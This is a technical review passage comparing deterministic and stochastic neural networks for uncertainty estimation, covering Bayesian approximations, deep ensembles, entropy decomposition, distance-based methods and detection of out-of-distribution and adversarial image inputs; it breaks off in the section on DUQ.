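# Deterministic and stochastic neural networks for uncertainty estimation: cost, interpretability, and detection of adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

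## What makes a network deterministic or stochastic, and why compare them?

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means giving each prediction a number that indicates how likely it is to be wrong. A neural network is a long chain of simple mathematical steps whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on examples. Uncertainty estimates are necessary because a network produces an output for any input of the right size, whether or not it resembles those examples. Researchers estimate uncertainty in two main ways. Some compute it from a deterministic network, which always gives the same output for the same input. Others use a stochastic network, which draws some of its parts at random each time it makes a prediction, and treat the spread of its outputs over several runs as the uncertainty.

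Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives three pictures. The first shows an ordinary dog. A useful uncertainty score would be low, and a system using the classifier could act on its answer. The second shows a cactus. Neither "cat" nor "dog" is correct, so the score should be high, and the system could decline to answer or pass the picture to a person. The third is the dog picture again, with pixel changes too small to notice but chosen to make the classifier output "cat". One of the two answers is correct this time, but the classifier gives the other, so the score should again be high.

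An ordinary classifier already outputs something that looks like such a score. Its last step, the softmax function, turns a raw score z for each class into a probability: exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ) for class j. These probabilities always add up to one, so a network that only knows cats and dogs must split the full probability between them even when it is shown a cactus. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) illustrates the problem with an output of 0.15 for one class and 0.85 for the other. Only the difference between raw scores matters, so scores of 11.7 and 10 give the same 85% as scores of −8.3 and −10. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bird whose features may fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, so that "cat" gets most of the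 probability. However, Fakour and colleagues cite work in which softmax confidence picks out unfamiliar inputs reasonably well, provided that the network is deep, the labels are clean and nobody is attacking the network.

### Randomness at prediction time

A forward pass is one computation of the network from input to output. Gawlikowski and colleagues define a deterministic network as one in which every forward pass on the same input gives the same result. In a stochastic network, two passes on the same input generally give different results.

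In *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) distinguish stochastic networks with random weights from those with random activations, the values passed from layer to layer. In both cases, each pass through the network amounts to drawing one model θ from a probability distribution p(θ) and computing its output. The uncertainty about a photograph is low if the sampled models agree and high if they disagree.

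A network whose training involves randomness can still be deterministic. Training usually starts from random weights, and Fakour and colleagues point out that two runs of the same design can produce different models, with different softmax probabilities for the same image. Once training stops, the weights of each model are fixed, and each model is deterministic. Dropout switches off random units during training to stop them from relying too much on one another. It is usually turned off afterwards, which leaves a deterministic network. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and compares several passes, so the same trained weights give a stochastic network.

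Randomness in training affects how a single output can be interpreted. Suppose a network for handwritten digits gives its most likely digit a probability of only 0.3. This output alone doesn't show whether another training run would have produced 0.3 or 0.9. Fakour and colleagues consider the case where ten separately trained networks all return 0.3. The 0.3 is then well established, and the low probability reflects how badly the digit is written.

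This is the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. A photograph too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog has high aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the training data don't determine, and more data could reduce it. The cactus should have high epistemic uncertainty. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) follows most of the field in defining aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain even if the true probabilities were known.

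The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, however. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Fakour and colleagues reproduce an example in which two classes overlap when a model has one measurement of each object, and this overlap counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Adding a second measurement separates the classes but scatters the examples over a larger space with more empty regions, so epistemic uncertainty increases.

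"Stochastic" describes how a network computes, not whether its scores are meant to express epistemic uncertainty. *Inherent Weight Normalization in Stochastic Neural Networks* (2019) presents a network that is random in both training and use, and lists reasons to want randomness other than epistemic uncertainty, such as learning distributions with several separate peaks. A deterministic network can also have an output designed to express epistemic uncertainty. For example, Dirichlet-output networks return a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of them.

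### Three mechanisms instead of two labels

Gillis and Trappenberg's classification is more useful than the labels "deterministic" and "stochastic", which leave out many differences between methods. They sort methods by how each one produces the set or distribution of predictions used to estimate uncertainty.

| Mechanism | At prediction time | Same output on a repeat? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
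| Explicit members | Several predictors with their own fixed parameters each give an answer | Yes | Deep ensembles |
| Posterior sampling | The method draws weights at random, several times, from a distribution fitted to the training data | No | Most Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout, sampled Bayesian last layers |
| Closed-form predictive | A formula yields a distribution from one fixed pass | Yes | Dirichlet-output networks, Bayesian last layers with an analytic formula |

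Deep ensembles, which consist of several separately trained networks, are hard to classify. Each member is deterministic, and so is the whole ensemble, but it estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several predictions and needs several forward passes, as a stochastic network does. When a deep ensemble beats a single network, the result supports comparing predictions from different models, but not using randomness at prediction time.

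Bayesian last layers appear in two rows. A network of this kind has fixed weights in every layer except the last, where the weights have a probability distribution. The method is stochastic if software samples the last layer repeatedly, and deterministic if it uses an analytic formula instead. The formula is the default for two of the methods that Gillis and Trappenberg place in both rows.

They also classify methods by the part of the network that the mechanism covers: the whole network, only the last layer on top of a shared body, or a single deterministic network. Test-time augmentation fits none of the rows, and Gawlikowski and colleagues treat it as a separate category. In this approach, a fixed network processes several altered copies of the input, such as rotated ones, so the variation comes from outside the network.

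### Unfamiliar and altered inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source or class absent from training. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near-OOD because it resembles the training classes, and a cactus is far-OOD because it does not. Large experiments mostly use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. Hofman and colleagues use the SSB-hard and NINCO datasets as near-OOD, and iNaturalist plant photographs and a set of surface textures as far-OOD. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO as 5,879 images from 64 classes, with no image containing an object from ImageNet's classes.

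An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose to make the network err. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x so that the classifier gives a different answer for x′ = x + δ than for x, while the size of δ stays within a bound ε. The most common of several measures of size is the largest change to any single pixel value. A frequent bound is ε = 8/255, which means that no value may move by more than 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The bound is meant to keep the picture's true class the same. It also makes claims of robustness comparable, since a defence that holds at 1/255 may fail at 8/255.

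Out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs differ in ways that matter for an uncertainty score. The cactus belongs to no known class and may lie far from all the training data, while the altered dog belongs to a known class, lies very close to a familiar photograph, and was changed deliberately to mislead the network. A score that is sensitive to one kind of input may therefore not be sensitive to the other.

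### How researchers grade an uncertainty score

The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of normal inputs that pass as normal against the share of abnormal inputs that do, for every threshold on the uncertainty score. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With an AUROC of 0.78, an unfamiliar photograph has a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one in 78% of random pairs.

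In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), a detector that uses only the largest raw class score of an ImageNet classifier reaches 0.78 on SSB-hard, with a false positive rate of 69.7%. By the usual convention, this rate is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. Among 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show unknown classes, it would flag about 30 of those 100, along with 495 photographs of known classes.

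The labels "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" predict only roughly how hard inputs are to detect, so an AUROC means little without the name of the dataset. In the same experiments, plain softmax confidence has a much lower AUROC on SSB-hard (near, 0.77) than on iNaturalist (far, 0.94), but almost the same AUROC on NINCO (near, 0.84) and textures (far, 0.85).

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise declines. To evaluate the score, Hofman and colleagues reject a growing share of the test images, starting with the most uncertain, measure accuracy on the rest, and report the area under the resulting curve. The test images include no unknown classes, so the score only has to identify the classifier's own mistakes. Good results at selective prediction do not guarantee good OOD detection. In their ImageNet experiments, an ordinary single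 network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles clearly outperformed it at detecting far-OOD images.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. A well-calibrated classifier correctly labels 80% of the photographs to which it assigns 80% confidence. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence value would ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated classifier but leave its AUROC unchanged, so better calibration does not by itself show better detection.

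### The judgement that deterministic is cheaper and stochastic detects better

Karunanayake and colleagues survey research that treats adversarial and OOD inputs together, and they compare deterministic and stochastic networks in a passage that cites no experiment. They write that deterministic networks are simpler to train, interpret and deploy, and use computing resources efficiently, but may struggle with adversarial and OOD inputs. They say stochastic networks can quantify uncertainty, which makes them "more effective in adversarial and OOD detection", but require more computation, are harder to implement and produce outputs that are harder to interpret.

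It combines several claims that can be true or false independently. The claim about cost covers both training and running, which can differ, since Monte Carlo dropout needs no special training but takes several passes per prediction. The only reason given for the claim about interpretability is the added randomness, and it is unclear whether the difficulty is in following the network's computation or in understanding its answer. The claim about detection is two claims, one about OOD inputs and one about adversarial inputs. Its scope is also limited, because the attacker in that part of the survey tries to fool the classifier but doesn't try to keep the uncertainty score low.

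The labels are also a problem. Just before the passage, Karunanayake and colleagues present prior networks as their example of a stochastic network. A prior network's output describes a Dirichlet distribution, which may be why "stochastic" seemed to fit, but the network computes that output in one fixed pass and gets the same result every time for the same input. Gawlikowski and colleagues list prior networks among single deterministic methods, Gillis and Trappenberg put them in the closed-form row, and *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) also classifies the closely related evidential networks as deterministic.

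The mislabelling changes what the survey's example supports. The survey reports that attackers who knew the defence needed significantly more computation to defeat prior networks than to defeat networks with Monte Carlo dropout. If we call a network stochastic when it relies on repeated passes, the example shows a deterministic network withstanding attack better than a stochastic one.

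## How does a stochastic network turn randomness into an uncertainty score?

A stochastic network's uncertainty score depends on how much its predictions for the same input disagree. This disagreement is useful only if it is large where the training data don't determine the answer, and most methods use Bayesian statistics to achieve this.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights w. Before training, this distribution is the prior, p(w), often a plain Gaussian centred on zero. The training data D make some weights more plausible than others, and Bayes' rule gives the updated distribution, the posterior:

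p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. To predict the label y of a new input x, the Bayesian recipe takes the prediction of every possible network and weights it by that network's posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This integral is the posterior predictive distribution. Networks that fit a set of cat and dog photographs well will mostly make similar predictions for another ordinary dog, but their predictions for a cactus may differ. With unlimited data, the posterior would shrink around a single solution, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, and epistemic uncertainty would vanish.

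Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Instead, researchers replace the posterior with an approximation q(w), draw T networks from it and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, wₜ)

Each term requires one forward pass. More passes make the average more precise but cannot correct a poor q(w), so the methods below differ mainly in how they obtain q(w).

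### Variational inference

Variational inference restricts q(w) to a simple family of distributions and searches that family for the one closest to the posterior. The most common choice, the mean-field Gaussian, gives every weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and treats the weights as independent.

"Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of ln q(w) − ln p(w) over weights drawn from q. The posterior itself is unknown, but substituting Bayes' rule rewrites the divergence in terms that a computer can estimate:

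KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D)) = KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[ln p(D | w)] + ln p(D)

The term ln p(D) is the same for every q, so it does not affect training. The divergence from the prior penalises complicated solutions, and the expected log-likelihood E_q[ln p(D | w)] rewards networks that fit the training labels.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to minimise this objective with ordinary training tools. Each training step goes as follows:

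1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε, where σ = ln(1 + exp(ρ)) keeps the standard deviation positive.
3. Run the training examples through the resulting network and evaluate the objective.
4. Compute the gradient and adjust μ and ρ.

Because the noise ε is kept separate from μ and ρ, the sampled weight changes smoothly with both, so their gradients can be computed. The method uses the same gradients as ordinary training, scaled and shifted, but has twice as many parameters to learn. Each pass at prediction time draws new noise.

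The independence assumption is a serious restriction. One weight can often rise while another falls with little change in the output, and independent Gaussians cannot represent this trade-off. *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (Ryum and Kang, 2026) summarises several known failures of mean-field inference. In one, many hidden units revert to the prior. In another, which Coker and colleagues proved for a class of fully connected networks, the predictions of the best mean-field solution approach those of the untrained prior as the network grows wider.

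### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets its distribution q(w) by randomly switching off units. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) write a layer's random weight matrix as W = M · diag(z), where M holds the learned weights and each entry of z is 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Each zero switches off one unit, so each pass is a draw from q(w). The average over T passes approximates the posterior predictive distribution.

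Gal and Ghahramani's main result is that ordinary dropout training, with the usual penalty on large weights, approximately minimises a variational objective. Minimising this objective fits an approximation to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that defines probabilities over functions directly.

The Bayesian interpretation is less rigorous than it looks. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* extends the same reasoning to networks that skip whole blocks of layers at random. The paper acknowledges that the divergence between such an on-or-off distribution and a continuous prior is ill-posed, and replaces it with the penalty on large weights. There is also a practical problem, which Gillis and Trappenberg point out. The drop rate controls both how strongly dropout regularises training and how large the estimated uncertainty is. Unless a method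 learns the rate, part of the spread reflects a value someone chose in advance.

Some methods randomise activations but are not presented as approximations of a posterior. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, let each unit switch at random between two activation functions, the nonlinear formulas applied to its inputs. No unit is dropped, so each pass keeps information that dropout would discard. The uncertainty score is the variance of the class probabilities over five passes.

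### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples of the network's weights from the posterior without assuming its shape. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) explains it as the simulation of a moving particle. The particle's position is a full set of weights, and the ground beneath it is low where the posterior probability is high. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, uses gradients to follow its path, and proposes its endpoint as the next sample. It then accepts or rejects the proposal using a test that corrects for errors in the simulation.

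That test compares the posterior at two points, so the unknown p(D) cancels out. The gradients let the particle travel far between samples instead of wandering aimlessly, and *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the method's popularity to this. Given unlimited time, the samples follow the true posterior.

HMC can take too long to explore the whole posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran it on modern networks, using the whole training set for every gradient and spreading the work over hundreds of specialised processors. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022), Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues examined three independent runs released by that project, all for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. If each run had covered the whole posterior, the three should have made nearly the same predictions. All three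 agreed on 90% of ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% under some kinds of image corruption. Resampling within a single run gave agreement above 94% throughout, so a shortage of samples does not explain the gap. Even with this much computation, each run had apparently explored only part of the posterior.

HMC is also stochastic only in a loose sense. It uses randomness to generate a list of weight settings, but a user who stores the list and reuses all of it will get the same output for a given input every time.

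### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a finished deterministic network. Ordinary training finds weights w* at or near a local peak of the posterior. Close to a peak, the logarithm of the posterior looks like an upside-down bowl:

ln p(w | D) ≈ ln p(w* | D) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at w*, including the prior's contribution. The expression on the right is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where changing the weights sharply increases the loss, because the data constrain the weights tightly there, and wide in directions where the loss barely changes.

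*laplax* (2025), a software package for this method, presents it as a step that turns a standard trained network into a Bayesian one. The obstacle is the size of H, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Practical versions store a compact approximation of H for each layer or treat only the last layer as uncertain. As with a Bayesian last layer, either version is stochastic if it samples from the resulting Gaussian and deterministic if it uses an analytic formula.

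### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble does not require a distribution over weights. It consists of M networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order, and it averages their predictions. It uses the same M networks for every prediction, so the trained ensemble is deterministic.

A deep ensemble averages predictions with the same formula as Bayesian methods, but over M fixed networks instead of T random draws. For this reason, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) describes the ensemble as a set of point masses at peaks of the posterior and a rough version of Bayesian averaging. It is rough because adding members does not make the ensemble converge to the true posterior.

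For any convex loss, the loss of the averaged prediction is no higher than the average loss of the ensemble members, although the best member may have a lower loss. For example, if one member assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1, their losses, measured as −ln p, are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69. The same inequality applies to samples from a stochastic network, so it cannot explain why one set of predictions would be more useful than another.

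### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The usual way to turn several predictions into a score is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities pₖ, it is H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, measured in nats. It equals 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when two classes split it evenly.

Let pₜₖ be the probability that prediction t gives to class k, and let p̄ₖ be the average over all T predictions. The entropy of the average is the total uncertainty. Writing out one of its two factors p̄ₖ as an average gives

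H(p̄) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σₖ pₜₖ ln p̄ₖ

Since ln p̄ₖ = ln pₜₖ − ln(pₜₖ / p̄ₖ), the sum separates into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) + (1/T) Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ p̄)

The average of the individual entropies, called the expected entropy, is the part that remains even when every network agrees. Researchers usually interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. The average divergence from p̄ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It measures how much, on average, learning which network to use would reduce uncertainty about the label. Researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

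Two members of an ensemble can show the difference. The outputs below are for cat and dog, in that order.

| Outputs of the two members | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

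Given a blurred photograph, both members might predict an even split. Their predictions agree, so mutual information is zero. Given a cactus, they might make confident predictions that contradict each other. The average is still (0.5, 0.5), but mutual information is now about 0.64 nats. Keeping the separate predictions can therefore be useful, because the average alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Hofman and colleagues use total uncertainty to decide whether a system should answer, and epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs.

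The bottom row shows the dangerous case, in which both members confidently call the cactus a cat and every score is low. Mutual information can reveal a gap in the training data only if the members make different predictions for inputs in that gap.

These scores can be calculated from any set of predictions. Raising a dropout network's drop rate at prediction time, for example, will generally increase the mutual information even though the evidence in the data has not changed. The variance score of Sarhangzadeh and colleagues is also hard to interpret. They describe it as combined uncertainty, but it is zero when two passes both return (0.5, 0.5). On that input it behaves like mutual information and misses the ambiguity that total entropy would register.

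### Do samples around one solution disagree enough?

A method that measures uncertainty by disagreement needs networks that fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, proposed that deep ensembles are better at producing such networks than most approximate Bayesian methods. Training can be pictured as a descent through a landscape whose height is the loss, with many separate low regions called basins. Most approximate Bayesian methods describe the area around a single solution in one basin, while the separate training runs of a deep ensemble end in different basins.

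Experiments on CIFAR-10 and other image datasets compared variants of one trained network with networks trained separately. The variants were made by moving the trained weights in random directions, applying dropout, or sampling from one of two kinds of Gaussian fitted to the weights visited late in training. Even variants with weights far from the original's could classify almost every image the same way. Their predictions became more different mostly as their accuracy fell, whereas the separately trained networks were accurate and still made different predictions.

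The methods differed most on unfamiliar images. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, disagreement among five networks was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.155 for random directions and 0.034 for the simpler Gaussian, which treats each weight independently. As printed, the paper's formula adds the five divergences instead of averaging them, which would make 0.384 equal to about 0.077 nats of mutual information but leave the ratios between methods unchanged. These figures don't measure detection, because a method with little disagreement on house numbers could still detect them well if it had even less disagreement on familiar photographs.

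Later work supports the observation but complicates the explanation. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, studied how good an ensemble can be if all its members must share a basin. They counted members as sharing a basin if a blend of their weights still worked as a network. Blending the weights of an ordinary five-member deep ensemble lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. To build an ensemble that passed the test, they trained one network for a while, then split it into five runs that saw the data in different orders. That ensemble reached 75.9% accuracy, against 78.2% for the deep ensemble and about 73.4% for a typical single member.

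Lion and colleagues then trained networks in one basin to imitate the outputs of networks from other basins. This raised the shared-basin ensemble to 77.6%, nearly closing the gap, though the result was less clear for vision transformers, another type of image network. They concluded that a single basin contains much of the needed variety but that training does not easily find it without help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) supports this with evidence that networks in one low-loss region share only a fraction of their predictions when they do not fit the data perfectly.

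Accuracy, though, is only indirect evidence of how well an ensemble estimates uncertainty. Averaging raised the imitation-trained ensemble about 2.2 points above its typical member, compared with 4.7 points for the ordinary deep ensemble. Much of the imitation-trained ensemble's improvement came from better individual networks, so its members may not disagree as usefully.

Whether there appears to be a barrier between two Bayesian solutions also depends on whether one evaluates the mean weights or averages over random samples. Ryum and Kang took pairs of separately trained mean-field networks and moved gradually from one to the other. In very wide networks, the networks at the mean weights stayed fairly good along the way once their confidence had been recalibrated, but the averages over random samples became much worse. At the midpoint, the layers produced weaker signals, so the same random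 noise in the weights had about four times as much energy relative to the signal. Shrinking the noise along the path removed most of the problem, which suggests that the apparent barrier was largely due to the amount of noise.

Having several fixed members doesn't guarantee that they will disagree, either. In BatchEnsemble, the members share most of their weights and differ only by small multiplying factors. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares four such members with a deep ensemble on handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar inputs, while the deep ensemble's members disagreed substantially.

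Sampling around one solution still has some value. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tests both approaches on networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Within the range of table sizes used in pretraining, deep ensembles improved a likelihood-based score by 1.7–3.1% over their average member. A variational method improved on its own mean network by 0.2–2.5%, with little further gain beyond about eight samples. Gillis and Trappenberg report that combining the two approaches, by sampling around several separately trained networks, closes much of the gap between one-basin sampling and deep ensembles.

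Fort and colleagues were right that common sampling methods miss useful variety. But their experiments explored around a finished solution, and Lion and colleagues found more variety by splitting training earlier. The sampling methods seem to miss this variety because of how they search, not because of the randomness or the basin itself.

### How much of the network needs to be random?

The strict Bayesian recipe makes every weight uncertain. Sharma and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary, on both theoretical and practical grounds.

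Their theorem is about which output distributions a network can produce. Any such distribution can be written as y = f(η, x), where η is random noise and f is a fixed function. A network therefore only needs to carry the noise and an intact copy of the input to its later layers, which can learn f. For an output of n numbers, n random biases (the constants that units add to their inputs) are generally enough if the network is wide enough and f is continuous. Making a whole layer random can do harm because it may destroy information about the input.

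The point is even simpler for classification, because a deterministic network can output any class probabilities directly. The theorem therefore describes what a network can express, and does not guarantee that training will produce high uncertainty for a cactus.

In experiments covering four ways of fitting the distribution and eight datasets, Sharma and colleagues found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. With the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, a network with random weights only in its input and output layers slightly outperformed a fully random one, with 1/900 as many random weights. With HMC on small regression problems, they tested on the middle tenth of the data along one feature, which they had left out of training. As they made more weights random, predictions in this gap first improved and then got worse.

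The most telling comparison used variational inference on CIFAR-100. A deterministic network had 79.3% accuracy and a loss of 0.862, while a fully random network did worse, at 77.7% and 0.944. A network with randomness only in its last block and output layer had 79.0% accuracy and the lowest loss, 0.834, even though its settings were untuned. These experiments measured accuracy and likelihood, including on corrupted images, but not the detection of unknown classes or adversarial inputs.

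The partly random network's results suggest that the fully random network did worse because a crude distribution was fitted to millions of weights at once, not because randomness itself hurts. Testing only the deterministic and fully random networks would not have separated these two explanations. A fair comparison between deterministic and stochastic networks has to specify which layers are random and how the researchers fitted the distribution over their weights.

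## How can a deterministic network estimate uncertainty in one pass?

A deterministic network produces only one prediction per pass, so its uncertainty cannot be estimated from the spread of several predictions. Some methods instead use the class scores of an ordinary classifier, and others measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Dirichlet-output networks have outputs meant to express uncertainty directly.

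### Scores from an ordinary classifier

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the largest softmax probability. Another is the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With three classes, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same largest probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 nats.

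The energy score keeps the overall level of the raw class scores, which softmax discards:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Raw scores of 11.7 and 10 give the same probabilities as scores of −8.3 and −10, but the first pair has an energy of −11.9 and the second has an energy of 8.1. Higher energy is supposed to indicate a less familiar input.

Ordinary training does little to ensure that familiar images get lower energy than unfamiliar ones. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Adding the same constant to all of an input's raw scores changes its energy but not its loss. As Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, one version of the method therefore adds a penalty that pushes the energy of familiar images below one threshold and that of a separate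 set of unfamiliar images above another. This version needs unfamiliar images during training.

Softmax confidence has a different weakness because it depends on an input's distance from the boundary between classes, not its distance from the training data, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. A classifier trained without cacti will still confidently label a cactus "cat" if the input falls far on the cat side of the boundary.

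Softmax entropy can also vary arbitrarily between training runs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) derives this from the split of total entropy into expected entropy and mutual information. Suppose a deep ensemble gives a cactus and a blurred dog the same total entropy, but gives the cactus higher mutual information. The cactus must then have lower expected entropy, so at least one member gives it a lower softmax entropy than the blurred dog. Used alone, that member would rank the two pictures in the wrong order. In a one-dimensional experiment with five networks, softmax entropy was reliably high where the classes overlapped, but in a gap with no training data it was high for some networks and low for others.

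### Distances in feature space

Feature space contains the vectors z = f(x) that a network computes just before its output layer. A detector can record where the training examples lie in this space and measure how far a new input is from them. The Mahalanobis distance from class c is

d_c(z) = √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The uncertainty score is the smallest of these distances. The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its usual spread. A shift of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where familiar features have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 2.

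Lee and colleagues applied this distance to already trained networks. Mukhoti and colleagues note that the method also required altering the inputs, combining several layers and tuning on unfamiliar examples to get competitive results. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that these steps may have been needed because the feature space was unconstrained.

### Feature collapse and the two-sided condition

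Feature collapse occurs when a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and illustrates the cause with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, that both usually lie within a few units of zero. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors, so the most accurate classifier ignores x₂. It may give (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), in which case distances computed from those features cannot distinguish the two inputs.

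It isn't always clear whether a detector should tell them apart. A value of 1,000 for x₂ deserves attention if x₂ is a medical measurement, but can be ignored if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels don't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to assume which changes matter.

The usual assumption is that distances in feature space should roughly follow distances between inputs. For positive constants L₁ and L₂, and any two inputs x and x′,

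L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The bi-Lipschitz condition limits how much a network can shrink or stretch the distances between inputs when it maps them to features. The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping different inputs apart, and the upper bound ensures smoothness, so that tiny changes to the input don't move the features far.

Residual connections offer a way to satisfy both bounds. A residual block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it: h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1. By the triangle inequality,

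(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

The correction can't fully cancel the original difference. For B such blocks in a row, the constants become (1 − α)ᴮ and (1 + α)ᴮ.

Spectral normalisation is meant to keep α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method computes an estimate λ̂ of this norm by repeated multiplication. If λ̂ exceeds a chosen limit c, the method replaces W with cW/λ̂. Common activation functions don't stretch distances, so the outputs of a block with one such matrix are at most c times as far apart as its inputs.

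The residual connection is essential to preventing feature collapse. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) credits spectral normalisation with this, but spectral normalisation alone only limits how much the network stretches distances between inputs, and a network that maps every input to the same point also satisfies that limit.

With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the lower constant is about 0.001, so the guarantee still allows the network to shrink some differences a thousandfold. Other components, such as dropout and batch normalisation, can rescale a block, which is why Liu and colleagues leave c adjustable. The proof also uses Euclidean distance, which for images is based on differences in pixel values, so moving a dog slightly to one side can change many pixels without making the picture unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually preserve meaningful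 distances, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this.

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, object that spectral normalisation works only with residual layers. They also cite a theorem that the outputs of a very smooth function of Gaussian inputs cluster around their mean, and they take this as a sign of collapse. But a detector that rescales distances loses nothing if they all shrink by the same factor. They instead describe each input by how similar its features are to a set of learned reference vectors, or prototypes. They prove an upper bound for this description but no lower bound, and it can't separate inputs whose features have already collapsed, so the case for prototypes is mainly experimental.

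### DUQ

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with distances to class centroids. Each class c has a learned matrix W_c and a centroid e_c, a vector of n numbers. The match between an input and a class is

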